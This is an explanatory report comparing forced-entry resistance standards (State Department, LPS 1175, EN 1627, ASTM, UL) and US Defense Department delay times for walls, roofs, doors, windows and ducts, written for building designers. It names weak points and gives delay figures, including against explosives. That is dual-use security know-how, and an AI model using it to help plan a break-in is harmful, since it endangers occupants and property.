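Two hypothetical doors, A and B, could both earn a 15-minute rating when one sample of each is tested. Copies of door A always give way after 16 or 17 minutes. Copies of door B last 40 minutes on average, but one in ten fails after 10 minutes, so the sample has a 10 percent chance of failing the test. If responders need 14 minutes to arrive, A is the better door because it always holds long enough. If they need 30 minutes, B is better because it usually holds that long and A never does.

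In four of the 1995 tests, attackers took an average of 3 minutes 37 seconds to get through the first wood panel, but the shortest time was 2 minutes 45 seconds. A planner who used the average would overestimate the delay by 52 seconds if an attacker chose the right spot. The times varied partly because different places were attacked and partly because of the team and chance, but four tests are too few to separate these effects.

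Analysts of nuclear security have the same problem, since reports often give only one time for each barrier. When they need a distribution, a common cautious approach is to treat the shortest recorded time as the average. In *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology*, Wyss, Hendrickson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, criticize the older practice of adding up the times for each task with little regard for uncertainty, stress or the loss of efficiency when people do several hard tasks in a row. That practice also assumes a highly capable attacker, and they describe the resulting times as worst-case and often unrealistic. In their view, this makes protection systems more expensive and more heavily staffed than they need to be.

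### Are the testers harsher than a crowd?

Although a test may be a small sample, the Sandia criticism suggests that it subjects the door to unusually bad conditions. The attackers are fit and rested, an expert has shown them where to work, and nobody is firing tear gas at them. Most real crowds would take longer to break through, so the rated time may understate the delay.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020), a manual for designers of military buildings, also treats some attackers as slower than testers. Its delay figures start from the time testers needed in the laboratory, or from estimates based on such tests. The Department then adds one time penalty for tools that are awkward to use and another, the "skill penalty", for attackers who use tools badly. It drops the skill penalty at level IV of its five-level threat scale, where it assumes attackers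 are skilled, and drops both penalties at level V. State's ratings include neither penalty, so they tend to understate how long unskilled attackers would take. The penalties don't apply to every tool, however, and may be small for a hammer.

The 1995 team was a partial exception to the use of expert testers. Its two regular members were new to the work but still broke through most of the panels, which suggests that strength and a good briefing can make up for a lack of experience when the wall is light.

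A passed test seems to be good evidence of resistance to the threat it was designed around, a spontaneous mob with hand tools. It is much weaker evidence of resistance to a prepared group, which would arrange for itself most of the advantages that testers have over a mob. Testing a well-made sample, however harshly, also doesn't reveal defects in other copies of the product, such as a window whose layers never stuck together. Manufacturers' claims need particular care, since the Department of Defense warns that manufacturers' figures may rest on limited testing or on assumptions.

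### From the laboratory to the building

Even a perfect copy of the tested window can lose its rating during installation. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security's 2016 design assumes a frame that grips about one inch (25 millimeters) of the glass around the edge. A frame with a shallower grip falls outside the design, however good the glass is. Installers of large windows may also have to apply the shatter-resistant film to the inner face after the glass is in place, because suction lifters may not hold on filmed glass. How well the film is applied then depends on workers at the site, perhaps in heat and dust, with no laboratory to check it.

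In the Bureau's tests, larger SentryGlas samples did as well as smaller ones or better, which fits with Revision H's reported rule that makers can enlarge a certified window more freely than they can shrink it. The Bureau set a practical upper limit of about 6 by 12 feet (1.8 by 3.7 meters), though one manufacturer won certification in 2014 for a system of about 4 by 22 feet.

Aging is harder to account for, because a test on a new sample can't measure it. The U.S. State Department's *Effects of Delamination on Blast Resistance Windows* (2021), a request for research help, reports evidence that the bonds in the department's laminated windows weaken over time. This affects glass bonded to polyvinyl butyral (the usual interlayer in laminated glass), glass bonded to polycarbonate, and polycarbonate bonded to itself. Moisture can enter the polyvinyl butyral type from the edges. For the polycarbonate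 types, the most common explanation is that the materials expand and contract by different amounts as the temperature changes. Another is that lamination leaves stresses inside.

The Bureau wanted to find out whether the loss of adhesion reduced resistance to blast, and by how much. The request does not cover forced entry, but the question applies there too. Poor adhesion markedly reduced the performance of new SentryGlas windows, and an old window that has lost its adhesion may have a similar weakness. The comparison is uncertain because polycarbonate is itself tough, and a sheet of it might still keep people out after the glass has come away. A forced-entry test on windows from an old embassy would help to settle this.

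Russ Norris, the Bureau's research manager, predicted in DuPont's 2010 release that the new SentryGlas windows would not delaminate and would cost less to maintain, and the 2016 notice repeated both points. The design was only seven years old by then, a short record for a window that may stay in place for decades. The maintenance advantage is easier to accept, because staff can replace the film on the 2016 design without removing the glass, whereas the older windows had a protective inner layer that nobody could repair or replace on site once it was scratched.

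Doors have moving parts, so they need more attention than windows. The inspector in Kabul found the ground-down strike plates only by chance. Opening, closing and locking a door takes a minute and would reveal many such faults, but no quick check can show how long the door would now withstand an attack.

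## How do other standards compare, and can their minutes be converted?

British, European and other American organizations also rate doors and windows against break-ins, some in minutes and some by counting blows. A buyer who needs a State Department rating may be offered a door with a British or European one, and must decide whether that rating is adequate. USACE warns military designers that there is "no single uniform standard for forced entry resistance". The tests differ mainly in the tools used, the number of attackers, how the time is counted, and what counts as failure.

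### A letter for the tools and a number for the minutes

Britain's main standard, LPS 1175, belongs to BRE Global, a testing and certification company that is also reportedly on the State Department's list of approved laboratories. In *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020), a rating consists of a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, identifies the tools and how many attackers use them. The number is the minimum delay in minutes (1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20). A door rated C5 kept out one attacker with category C tools for five minutes.

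Category A covers tools that are easy to hide, such as short levers and screwdrivers, and limits their total weight to 2.5 kilograms. A small battery drill first appears in category B, a battery-powered grinder in D, gasoline-powered saws in G, and oxyacetylene cutting equipment in H. From category E upward, each attacker may bring 25 kilograms of tools. One person attacks in categories A to E, and two in F to H.

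Before Issue 8 of the standard, products had a single security rating from SR1 to SR8. *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* (Humphreys, 2019) dates the change to January 2, 2019. The old ratings tied each set of tools to one time. For example, SR3 was equivalent to C5, and SR6 to F10. A buyer who expected attackers with category F power tools, but had guards three minutes away, could not specify a three-minute product because the lowest rating against those tools required 10 minutes.

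The new system has 48 combinations, so the same buyer can now ask for F3. City Security Magazine's *An effective response to risk diversity* presents this as a way to save money. That is plausible, although the article was written by the head of a company that sells rated fences, which also benefits from a wider choice of ratings. BRE Global expects that no single product will meet some of the combinations, and suggests that buyers who need a long delay against heavy tools use several layers.

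The number in an LPS 1175 rating is the working time in minutes, when someone is using a tool on the product. The clock stops when the attackers rest or change tools and when the team leader calls an inspection. As in F3038, the rated time may therefore understate the delay against a small group. The whole test, including pauses, can last up to 20 minutes for a five-minute rating and up to an hour for a 20-minute rating. The attack ends when that time runs out, so a test with many interruptions could end before the attackers have used all of their working time.

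A product fails if an elliptical block 400 by 225 millimeters, and at least 300 millimeters long, passes through it. These are the dimensions of the test object in ASTM F3038. For products that aren't meant to keep a whole person out, such as key safes, the team can use a cylinder 125 millimeters across. The standard doesn't cover gunfire, explosives, chemicals or vehicles, and it assumes the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the product.

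BRE Global lets its test team make exploratory attacks to find the fastest method, whereas the F3038 team may not inspect the sample. BRE Global also selects the sizes likely to be weakest and mounts doors with the widest gaps and fewest fixings that the maker's instructions allow. The team also tests doors that are shut without every lock engaged, and these must reach at least A1.

BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* reports that more than 95 percent of security products fall short of their makers' expectations when first submitted. BRE sells tests and certificates, so it has an interest in publicizing that figure. Makers also often use first submissions to find weaknesses and improve a design, so the figure is a poor guide to the quality of finished products. It does suggest that makers' own estimates of delay are unreliable.

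As part of certification, BRE Global audits the makers after the initial test and tests further samples where appropriate. Such checks might catch a production fault like the badly bonded glass that the Bureau of Diplomatic Security reported in 2016.

### Delay in seconds

A newer BRE standard, LPS 1673, covers attacks by one violent intruder who doesn't care about noise. The intruder may want to harm a particular person, attack anyone within reach, or smash a display and grab the contents. In writing it, BRE drew on research by the National Protective Security Authority, the British government's adviser on physical security.

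Ratings under LPS 1673 combine a letter from A to D for the tool kit with a delay of 30, 60, 120, 180, 240 or 300 seconds. Secured by Design's *Windows & Glazing*, a guide from a police-backed crime prevention scheme, explains that an optional final "E" means the attacker also used a fire extinguisher. This matters in offices and shopping centers, where an intruder may find one on the wall. A product rated AR.B120 resisted tool kit B for two minutes in a test that didn't include an extinguisher.

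Short resistance times can still be useful in such an attack. BRE suggests using rated internal walls and doors to form a refuge. A minute or two might be enough for people nearby to get inside, though it might not be enough for police to arrive.

Selectaglaze's *Unyielding Security*, a window maker's description of its own tests, puts a sledgehammer or fire axe at the top of the threat range. In sledgehammer attacks, BRE's engineers take 60-second turns so that the effort doesn't slacken. The test represents a single intruder who never tires. A 300-second rating under LPS 1673 is therefore not equivalent to a five-minute rating under LPS 1175, which involves different tools and stops the clock for rests, even though both standards come from BRE.

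### Europe's quieter burglar

The European system uses four linked standards, EN 1627 to EN 1630, and six resistance classes, RC1 to RC6. BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the British edition of EN 1627, covers doors, windows, curtain walls, grilles and shutters, but not solid walls, roofs or industrial vehicle doors. EN 1627 sets the requirements, and the other three describe the tests, which use a steady load (EN 1628), impacts for the three lowest classes (EN 1629) and a person trying to break in by hand (EN 1630).

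The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026) gives attack times of 3 to 20 minutes across the European classes, with one attacker at a time. These are resistance times, which count only the attack itself. Like LPS 1175, the European tests also have a longer limit on total time. RC3, for example, is usually quoted as five minutes of resistance within a 20-minute test.

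The manual attack test in EN 1630 has a narrower purpose than the State Department's test. It covers weak points that the load tests don't assess well. BSI explains in the introduction that the attack methods and times are limited to avoid reassessing locks and handles, which have to meet their own standards. The test also doesn't assess how well the product stays fixed to the building, so a window could earn a high class and still come out of a poorly built wall.

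The lower classes are also based on a burglar who wants to be quiet. Thorpe's *Meesons defines LPS 1175 and EN1627-30:2011*, a trade article based on a revolving-door maker's views, says that this limits which tools the attacker may use in RC1 to RC3 and whether they may strike the product with them. The attacker also leaves the glass alone, because breaking it would be noisy. Counter Terror Business' *Protecting people and property* adds that the attacker in the lower classes is assumed to know little about the product. Both articles present LPS 1175 more favorably, and Thorpe describes the 2011 edition of the European standards, so they are weaker evidence than the standards. But Singapore's police also describe the European system as focused on stealth and burglary.

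In other respects, the European test is easier to pass. According to Thorpe, the testers attack only a fully locked door, and their test block represents a larger intruder than BRE's, so they have to make a larger opening.

British experts who voted against the 2021 standards objected to the variation between laboratories, and they believed that the standards missed attacks on locks that burglars in the UK were known to use. On the first point, EN 1630 argues that describing how to use each tool makes results easier to reproduce. That is probably true, but it also leaves testers less freedom to improvise.

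The best public evidence on how products with European ratings perform under another test comes from Richard Flint of BRE, whom Thorpe quotes. Specifiers had worried that these products might not provide the same delay under LPS 1175, and many makers submitted them to BRE. More than 90 percent of the RC4 products that BRE tested got no higher than SR2, or three minutes against category B tools, although buyers might have expected 10 minutes from the RC4 label.

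Flint doesn't give the number of products, and BRE owns the standard that did better in the comparison. The products may also have been unusual, since they reached BRE because someone doubted them. Even so, a failure rate above 90 percent is hard to explain by selection alone. It is good evidence that a buyer can't treat RC4 as 10 minutes under LPS 1175, but it isn't evidence that the products would fail against the quieter burglar the European test was written for.

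### American tests that count blows

Several American standards don't produce a time. ASTM F1233, for security glass, covers gunfire, blunt and sharp tools, heat and chemicals, but excludes power tools and any equipment that needs more than two people. According to ASTM, whether an attack on glass succeeds depends on the tools, the techniques and the time available. The test fixes the tools and techniques and lets the time vary, so a higher class means that the glass survived a harder sequence of attacks, however long they took.

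USACE compares F1233's Class IV tools with the "very low" grade on its five-grade severity scale, and the Class V tools with "low". A maker can test the glass against gunfire alone, tools alone, or gunfire followed by tools, so a buyer needs to know which of these tests the product passed.

ASTM F3561, *Standard Test Method for Forced-Entry-Resistance of Fenestration Systems* (2022), uses a machine instead of a human attacker. The laboratory first fires ten 5.56 mm rifle rounds to weaken a door or window. The bullets may go through, so a product that passes the test is not necessarily bullet-resistant. A 45-kilogram pendulum then strikes the product. The test has eight energy levels, from 68 to 542 joules, and at the highest the weight drops about 1.2 meters.

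Under F3561, the product fails if its mounting gives way or if a sphere 152 millimeters (6 inches) across fits through the hole. A hole that size is too small for most people to climb through, but big enough for an arm, which might reach a handle on the inside. F3561 is stricter in this respect than the State Department test, in which the smallest hole that ends the test has more than three times the area. F3561 also requires three identical specimens, which provide better evidence than one.

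UL 972 is an even simpler test. According to USACE, the laboratory drops a steel ball on the glass several times, from different heights and over a wide range of temperatures. The test represents a hit-and-run burglary of a shop, and USACE places it below its own "very low" grade.

Converting a count of blows into minutes requires knowing how quickly and accurately an attacker would strike. If a pane survives 50 blows, an attacker who strikes every two seconds needs at least 100 seconds, and one who strikes every six seconds needs at least five minutes. Both times hold only if the attacker hits as hard as the test requires and in the same places.

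| Test | Tools | Attackers | What the rating measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department standard | Listed tools, with no power tools at the five-minute level | Two at 5 minutes, six at 15 and 60 | 5, 15 or 60 minutes | A rigid box or cylinder passes through |
| LPS 1175 | Eight categories, from easily hidden tools to cutting torches | One in A to E, two in F to H | 1 to 20 minutes of working time | A block 400 by 225 mm passes through |
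| LPS 1673 | Blades and blunt tools, sometimes a fire extinguisher | One intruder, whom testers can represent in turns | 30 to 300 seconds | Forced entry |
| EN 1627 to 1630 | Six tool sets, mostly hand tools | One | Six classes, combining load tests with 3 to 20 minutes of resistance time | A block larger than BRE's passes through, or the product fails a load test |
| ASTM F1233 | Gunfire, hand tools, heat and chemicals | Varies, with no tool needing more than two people | The sequence of attacks survived | Forced entry or exit |
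| ASTM F3561 | Ten rifle rounds, then a pendulum | None | Impact energy, 68 to 542 joules | A 152 mm sphere passes through, or the mounting fails |
| UL 972 | A falling steel ball | None | Repeated impacts | The glass gives way |

### Singapore's attempt at a comparison

Singapore's police published their guidelines for building owners, engineers and security consultants in June 2026. The guidelines present LPS 1175 alongside EN 1627 and describe two American tests. The police advise owners not to benchmark one standard against another, because a product that lasts five minutes under one may not last five minutes under another. Their example is a door certified for five minutes against a covert attack, which might do badly against experienced people with heavy or powered tools.

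The guidelines recommend that an owner first consider how many attackers might come, what tools they would have, whether they would need to be quiet, and how long they could work. A remote building with little surveillance calls for a test with noisy tools. For a busy building where guards would hear a hammer and respond at once, a stealth test may fit better. The owner then sets the delay according to the response time.

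The police advice is less precise about specific rooms. It recommends that doors to critical rooms be certified to at least "LPS 1175, EN 1627 or equivalent", without giving a minimum class. By itself, this would allow an A1 door, which is tested for one minute against easily hidden tools. The guidelines also tell owners to assess the certified door's resistance time, so the requirement depends on that assessment. But "or equivalent" relies on the direct comparison that the guidelines advise against. The guidelines also state that a product with a higher rating will outperform one with a lower rating, which is reasonable to expect only within one standard, and not always even then.

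### When one rating implies another

One rating implies another only if the first test was at least as hard in every way that matters. A door that passes test X should also pass test Y if four conditions hold:

- every tool allowed in Y is also allowed in X;
- Y has no more attackers than X;
- Y lasts no longer than X, with both clocks counting the same activities;
- any hole that would fail the door in Y would also fail it in X.

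Both tests must also attack the same parts of the door in the same locked condition. If any of these conditions isn't met, the result of X doesn't determine the result of Y. Even if all of them are met, a second sample might fail by chance.

Within LPS 1175, a C5 door should also qualify for B3, because category C includes all the category B tools and five minutes is longer than three. But neither C10 nor F3 implies the other. The C10 door might last only a minute against two people with category F power tools. The F3 door should last at least three minutes against category C tools, but might give way after five. The old ratings avoided such cases because each step from SR1 to SR8 brought heavier tools and at least as much time. A single digit is enough to rank products in that sequence, but not to cover the other 40 combinations of tool category and time.

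Approximate conversion is possible when two standards are deliberately alike. Secured by Design describes STS 202, a standard from another British certification company, as having a similar range of tools and times to LPS 1175. It matches STS 202 ratings BR1 to BR6 with LPS 1175 ratings SR1 to SR6, in order. A buyer might therefore accept one for the other after checking the differences.

The State Department's five-minute test doesn't match any LPS 1175 category. Malone and Watt's two attackers had a two-person ram but no power tools. BRE allows a small battery drill from category B but no battering ram until category G, and it uses two attackers in categories F to H. The State Department's test is therefore harder than category B in some ways and easier in others, so a rating under one standard can't be converted into a rating under the other.

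### Sixty minutes against which tools?

Minutes can't be compared directly between standards, because a door that withstands hammers and crowbars for an hour might last only a few minutes against a power saw. The longest State Department rating is 60 minutes, three times the longest under LPS 1175, but the two standards test against different tools. An H20 door, rated under LPS 1175, held for 20 minutes of working time against two people with gasoline-powered saws and cutting torches. USACE places the State Department's tools near its "low" grade, and USACE's higher grades are for more powerful tools and, eventually, explosives.

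USACE also advises designers to specify forced-entry glass only for the "very low" and "low" grades. A window with a long State Department rating may be an excellent barrier to a mob, but USACE would not rely on glass against attackers in the "medium" grade.

UL 608, another American standard, covers vault doors and panels, and its Class 2 rating is also one hour. Singapore's police describe the test as an attack by two skilled people with hand tools and portable electric tools. The State Department's test has six attackers, which may make it harder in one respect, but withstanding electric tools for an hour probably requires a much stronger door.

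No single factor converts minutes against hand tools into minutes against power tools, because the ratio depends on each design's materials, locks and weak points. Suppose that doors A and B both last exactly 60 minutes against hand tools, and that a team with power tools gets through A in four minutes and B in 12. The factor is 15 for A and five for B, so someone who applied B's factor to A would expect 12 minutes and get four. The only way to find a design's factor is to test it with both sets of tools, which gives the buyer both times and makes the factor unnecessary.

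The BRE results for RC4 products can't provide a conversion factor either. Over 90 percent of the products achieved SR2 at most, and some may have done worse. Dividing RC4's 10 minutes by SR2's three would compare the ratings' nominal times rather than measured times.

### A door with two labels

Suppose a steel door with a glass panel has both a five-minute State Department rating and an RC3 rating. Both are usually quoted as five minutes, so they may seem to certify the same thing.

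A door with only an RC3 certificate might still fail the State Department's test. In the RC3 test, one person works with limited tools and doesn't attack the glass, while the State Department's test allows two people to attack it with sledgehammers and a ram from the start. If the glass lasts only three minutes, the door fails, and the RC3 attack would not have revealed that weakness. The glass in an RC3 door must meet a separate European standard, EN 356, but that standard classifies the glass and not the finished door.

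The State Department rating doesn't imply RC3 either. For RC3, the door must pass the steady-load and impact tests, and its locks must meet requirements that include key security. If one locking point gave way under the steady load but the others kept the door shut for six minutes against the two attackers, the door would earn its five-minute State Department rating but fail RC3. It could also fail RC3 because its lock is too easy to open with another lock's key, a weakness that wouldn't affect how long the door withstands hammers.

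The timing rules also differ. The State Department's two attackers work for five minutes without a break, or ten attacker-minutes. The single RC3 attacker also gets five minutes of attack time but may spread it over as many as 20 minutes, resting and thinking in between. Two people working continuously will probably do more damage to a strong panel, but one person with time to think might find a better place to pry.

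Passing both tests is better evidence of a door's resistance than passing only one, but the two times do not add up to 10 minutes. Neither test includes a battery-powered grinder, so the two certificates don't show how long the door would delay an attacker who has one. A buyer concerned about that threat needs a test that includes the tool, such as LPS 1175 at category D or above. If an embassy contract requires the State Department's rating, the maker of an RC3 door would have to submit the door for the State Department's own test.

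## How much delay do walls, roofs, doors, windows and ducts provide?

A State Department rating applies to one tested product, but a designer early in a project needs to know roughly how long a concrete wall or a steel roof would delay an attacker. The fullest public source is the U.S. Department of Defense manual *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (UFC 4-026-01, 2020), which lists delay times for more than 150 designs of wall, roof, floor, door, window and grille.

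In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense reissued the manual as a supplement for information only, and WBDG now lists the 2020 version as superseded. According to WBDG's *About the UFC Program*, military designers must follow "criteria" unless they get a waiver, while supplements contain guidance and best practices. The figures for walls, roofs, floors and doors did not change, but builders now have to meet them only if their contract includes them.

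### Four levels of attacker

The manual grades attackers by threat severity level, from I to V. Level I calls for no resistance to forced entry. The other four differ mainly in the tools that the attackers bring, and each includes the tools of the levels below it:

- Level II attackers have a limited set of hand tools that attract little attention.
- Level III attackers have any hand tools, plus power tools that carry their own power source, such as a battery.
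- Level IV attackers have any hand or power tools, and thermal tools such as cutting torches.
- Level V attackers also have explosives, up to the equivalent of 20 pounds (9 kilograms) of TNT.

The manual also assumes that attackers at the top of the scale have firearms, but only for use against guards, so its delay times don't measure bullet resistance. It treats six as the largest number of people who can work together effectively on one opening, which is also the size of the State Department's team for the 15- and 60-minute ratings.

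*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the 1993 military handbook that the manual replaced, had nearly the same tool sets, called low, medium, high and very high, although its top grade allowed 50 pounds of explosives. USACE puts the State Department's tools near "low" on its own scale. If USACE and the handbook mean the same thing by "low", a State rating corresponds to level II. But the attackers in the State Department's 1995 wall tests had sledgehammers, which the Defense Department assigns to level III, so level III is the safer column to compare with a State rating.

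### Attack time and penalties

The Defense Department's delay times combine the attack time, which is how long testers needed to make an opening of 96 square inches (619 square centimeters), with its penalties for awkward tools and unskilled attackers. If A is the attack time with the tools of a given level, t the tool penalty and s the skill penalty, the delay is:

- A + t + s at levels II and III;
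- A + t at level IV;
- A at level V.

The manual does not publish the penalties separately, but its tables can be used to estimate the tool penalty, t. Without explosives, level V attackers have the same tools and skill as level IV attackers, so the difference between the two delays should be the tool penalty. One 8-inch concrete wall delays level IV attackers for 15 minutes and level V attackers without explosives for 14. A 12-inch concrete floor delays them for 23 and 22 minutes, and a reinforced block wall for 5 and 4. The difference is one minute for seven of the ten concrete and block designs that have both figures.

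The tool penalty therefore seems to be about a minute, however thick the barrier is. That makes little difference to a 23-minute floor but is a fifth of a five-minute wall's delay. No pair of figures isolates the skill penalty in the same way, because attackers at levels III and IV differ in both tools and skill.

Like LPS 1175, the manual counts only working time, and it also leaves out the time needed to climb through the hole.

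### Walls

The table gives the published delay in minutes for a selection of elements. A dash means that the manual has no figure.

| Element | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Level V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stud wall with gypsum board on both sides | Under 1 | – | – | – |
| 8-inch reinforced concrete wall | – | 15 | – | – |
| 12-inch concrete wall, steel bars near both faces | – | – | 31 | 3 with explosives |
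| Roof of gravel and insulation on steel decking | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 10-inch concrete roof, two layers of bars | – | 30 | 30 | 5 with explosives |
| Personnel door designed for that level | 1 | 4 | None rated | None rated |
| Glass-clad polycarbonate window, 13/16 inch thick | 15 | 5 | 5 | None available |
| Grille of 3/4-inch steel bars, 3 inches apart | – | – | 3.5 | – |

An ordinary office partition delays even the weakest attackers for less than a minute. Hollow concrete block lasts only two minutes at level II, whether it is 8 or 12 inches (20 or 30 centimeters) thick. Filling the hollows with mortar and steel bars adds far more delay than extra thickness does. The manual has two entries for 12-inch block walls filled this way, with delays of 21 and 30 minutes at level II.

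Explosives remove most of the advantage of concrete. They cut the delay from the 12-inch wall in the table from 31 minutes to three, and thickening the wall restores that time slowly. The manual's minimum estimates are two minutes for 12 inches of heavily reinforced concrete, 4.5 minutes for 24 inches and 13 minutes for 48 inches. Few owners would build walls four feet thick to gain 13 minutes. The manual's alternative is to place the asset deep inside the building, so that attackers have to get through several barriers in turn, and to accept damage to the surrounding rooms.

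These figures are less precise than they look. The manual also lists a 12-inch concrete wall with a delay of 15 minutes at level IV, about half the 31 minutes in the table. That wall appears to have one layer of bars instead of two, which may explain part of the gap. Rounding probably explains some of it too. The last 12 entries in the wall table are all 1, 5, 15 or 30 minutes, which are also the minimum delays the manual sets for its four higher levels of protection. Those entries look like designs that someone judged good enough to meet a target, with the time rounded down to it, whereas the 31 minutes looks like a test result. The 15 minutes for the 8-inch wall is also one of the round numbers, and other 8-inch concrete walls range from 6 to 15 minutes at level IV.

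The manual's figures conflict more for concrete mixed with steel fibers. In its charts, this concrete can delay level IV attackers for up to 50 minutes, compared with 35 for ordinary reinforced concrete. But its wall table lists a 12-inch wall of the fiber concrete at seven minutes, compared with 31 for ordinary concrete with the same reinforcing bars. The tests probably differed in some way that the manual doesn't record, or one of the figures is wrong. A planner should treat any single entry as a rough guide, and test a sample if the required delay is close to the published one.

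### Roofs and floors

A common flat roof, with gravel and insulation over steel decking, provides one minute of delay at levels III and IV. Another entry for a similar roof gives seven minutes at level III and three at level IV. Even these higher figures are far below those for a concrete wall. The manual recommends concrete roofs at both levels. If an existing building has a light roof, it advises moving the asset away from the roof and exterior walls and building another barrier inside.

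A slab also resists less than a wall of the same thickness when the attackers are above it. To match a wall less than 12 inches thick, a concrete roof needs to be an inch thicker or have bars two sizes larger. A ceiling that can be attacked only from below can be an inch thinner than the wall. The floor table fits the rule for roofs. At level IV, a 12-inch floor provides 23 minutes of delay, about a quarter less than the 31 minutes for a wall with the same bars.

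Rooftop equipment creates further weak points. The U.S. Department of Defense gives fans, vents and filter banks little or no credit as barriers, because they usually sit over a large opening and their fixings are light. Designers have to make the opening smaller, put a grille in it or build a hardened cover around the equipment. Skylights and hatches need similar protection, because an intruder can get past a concrete roof by breaking through an ordinary skylight.

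### Doors

The manual's everyday personnel doors provide at least one minute of delay at level II and four at level III. It has no rated personnel doors for levels IV and V, but it lists much heavier doors for openings not used as entrances. One is 10 inches thick, with lightweight concrete between two half-inch steel plates, and provides 15 minutes of delay at level IV. A version with steel mesh in the concrete provides 30 minutes.

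The difference comes mostly from how people use the doors. An entrance needs a lock that works from outside and a leaf light enough for people, often including those with disabilities, to open many times a day. The heavy doors have blank outer faces and lock from the inside. According to the manual, strengthening a door's surface is pointless once the surface outlasts the lock and mountings, so thicker steel alone would not turn an office door into a level IV door.

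For entrances at levels IV and V, the manual suggests several level III doors in a row, or a vault door. Even on the generous assumption that each level III door would hold for four minutes against level IV tools, it would take four doors to match a 15-minute wall. The manual gives a Class 5 vault door only four minutes at level II, but gives a Class 6 door with drill-resistant steel 22 minutes at level III. Vault doors are awkward in daily use because, according to *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, they can't be fitted with access control or the push-bar hardware that lets people out in an emergency.

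The same handbook listed no high-grade doors and already gave four minutes for a medium-grade door, so the main door figure dates from 1993 or earlier. Battery-powered tools, which belong to level III, have improved greatly since then, so four minutes may now overstate the delay.

People inside must also be able to leave quickly in a fire. Where an occupied area needs an emergency exit, the manual recommends a light industrial door with an alarm sensor for detection and a forced-entry barrier farther inside for delay. Vehicle doors are no stronger than personnel doors. The manual gives their delay as one minute at level II and four minutes at level III, and reports no known commercial product that matches a level IV wall.

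### Windows

Commercial security windows provide up to five minutes of delay at level IV. The window in the table has a half-inch core of polycarbonate between layers of glass. A similar window with a core an eighth of an inch thinner provides only one minute at levels II, III and IV. Rounding probably explains part of this large difference, because both windows' delays match the manual's round targets.

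USACE more cautiously advises using forced-entry glass only for its two lowest grades. According to the Defense Department's manual, few commercial products resist level IV tools. A planner who needs five minutes of delay from a window at that level should therefore ask for the whole window to be tested with those tools.

At level V, the manual advises designers to leave out windows, make them too small for a person to fit through, or make them long slots less than 6 inches (15 centimeters) wide. Even a small window is a risk in or beside a door, because someone might reach through it to the lock.

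### Ducts and the 96-square-inch threshold

A duct or pipe passage can lead straight through a strong wall. The U.S. Department of Defense's rules for storing weapons and ammunition define a passable opening as one that has an area of at least 96 square inches and is at least 6 inches wide or high. Laboratories use this definition to decide when an attack has succeeded, and designers use it to decide which permanent openings need protection.

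The smallest rectangular hole that admits the State Department's test box measures 8 by 12 inches, which is also 96 square inches. But the box is rigid, so the hole's shape matters as well as its area. A slot of 6 by 16 inches has the same area and counts as passable in the Defense Department's system, but neither the box nor the State Department's 12-inch-wide test cylinder would fit through it. A round hole 11.1 inches across would also count as passable in the Defense Department's system, but it is too small for either object.

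Some tests therefore end earlier under the Defense Department's definition, which makes its delay times slightly more cautious. The definition is also easier to apply to a drawing, since an engineer can check the area and width of a duct without imagining a box moving through it. A rigid object works better in a laboratory, where the hole has ragged edges and someone has to decide quickly whether it is big enough. The manual describes its threshold as conservative, especially for an 18-inch wall or a 20-foot duct, where a person would have to crawl some distance through a tight space. For long conduits, it allows up to 144 square inches, depending on their layout, partly because bends impede movement.

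The manual words the threshold inconsistently. For openings under rooftop equipment, it calls for an area below 96 square inches and no dimension over 6 inches. That rule would exclude a 7-inch-square hole, which has an area of only 49 square inches and is not passable under the glossary's definition. It would also exclude a 5-by-24-inch slot, although the manual allows long slots under 6 inches wide as windows at level V. The glossary's definition fits the rest of the manual better, but a cautious designer can meet both.

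Keeping ducts below the threshold is hard in a building that needs a lot of air. The manual mentions exhaust ducts of up to 4 by 8 feet (1.2 by 2.4 meters). The area of a duct that size is 48 times the threshold, so a designer would need at least 49 smaller passages to match it, and more to make up for the added friction. Mechanical engineers have to know about the limit early, particularly in data centers, which need a lot of cooling.

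If a large opening is unavoidable, a grille adds some delay. The strongest in the manual's bar-spacing table provides 3.5 minutes at level IV, but only if builders anchor the bars at least 6 inches deep in concrete. The manual also describes filling a duct with a honeycomb of steel pipes at least two feet long, each too narrow for a person, but gives no delay time. At level V, it recommends a separate protective structure around the opening.

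### Matching the openings to the wall

Suppose a single-story building has 12-inch concrete walls, a steel-decked roof, security windows, and vents with the strongest grilles in that table. At level IV, the walls delay attackers for 31 minutes, the windows for 5, the grilles for 3.5 and the roof for 1. Even if the walls were thicker, attackers could still get in through the roof in about a minute.

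Replacing the roof with 10 inches of concrete raises its delay to 30 minutes, but the grilles then limit the building to 3.5 minutes. If the designer divides the vents into passages below the threshold, the windows become the weak point at five minutes. Removing the windows leaves the entrance, for which the manual has no rated door at this level. An owner who wants 15 minutes has to deal with the roof, vents, windows and entrance before the last 16 minutes of the wall's delay add any protection. An 8-inch wall from the upper end of the published range would work as well, and the savings could pay for a better entrance.

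### Blank entries

Most elements in the manual have a delay time for only one or two threat severity levels, and the manual's instructions for the other levels contradict each other. Designers should use the figure for the next lower level, according to the paragraph on the design worksheet, but should choose another element or use the next higher level, according to the paragraph on reading the tables. Both paragraphs are still in the version the U.S. Department of Defense issued in February 2026.

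Using the higher level's figure is conservative, because an element that lasts five minutes against better tools and more skill should last at least that long against worse tools and less skill. The lower level's figure can greatly overstate the delay. For example, a standard hollow metal door with a reinforced lock and hinges has a delay of five minutes at level II but only one minute at level III. If the level III figure were missing, a designer who followed the worksheet would use five minutes instead of one.

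The manual's advice on strengthening old buildings seems to contain such an error. It lists a layer of plywood between two sheets of high-strength steel as adding 14 minutes of delay at level IV. In the wall table, a nearly identical panel provides 14 minutes at level II and five minutes at level V without explosives, with no figure for level IV. Adding the one-minute tool penalty to the level V figure suggests about six minutes at level IV, less than half the 14 minutes listed. A steel and plywood lining may still be worthwhile, but its designer should assume about six minutes until a test with level IV tools supports the higher figure.

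## How do the ratings of single elements add up to the protection of a facility?

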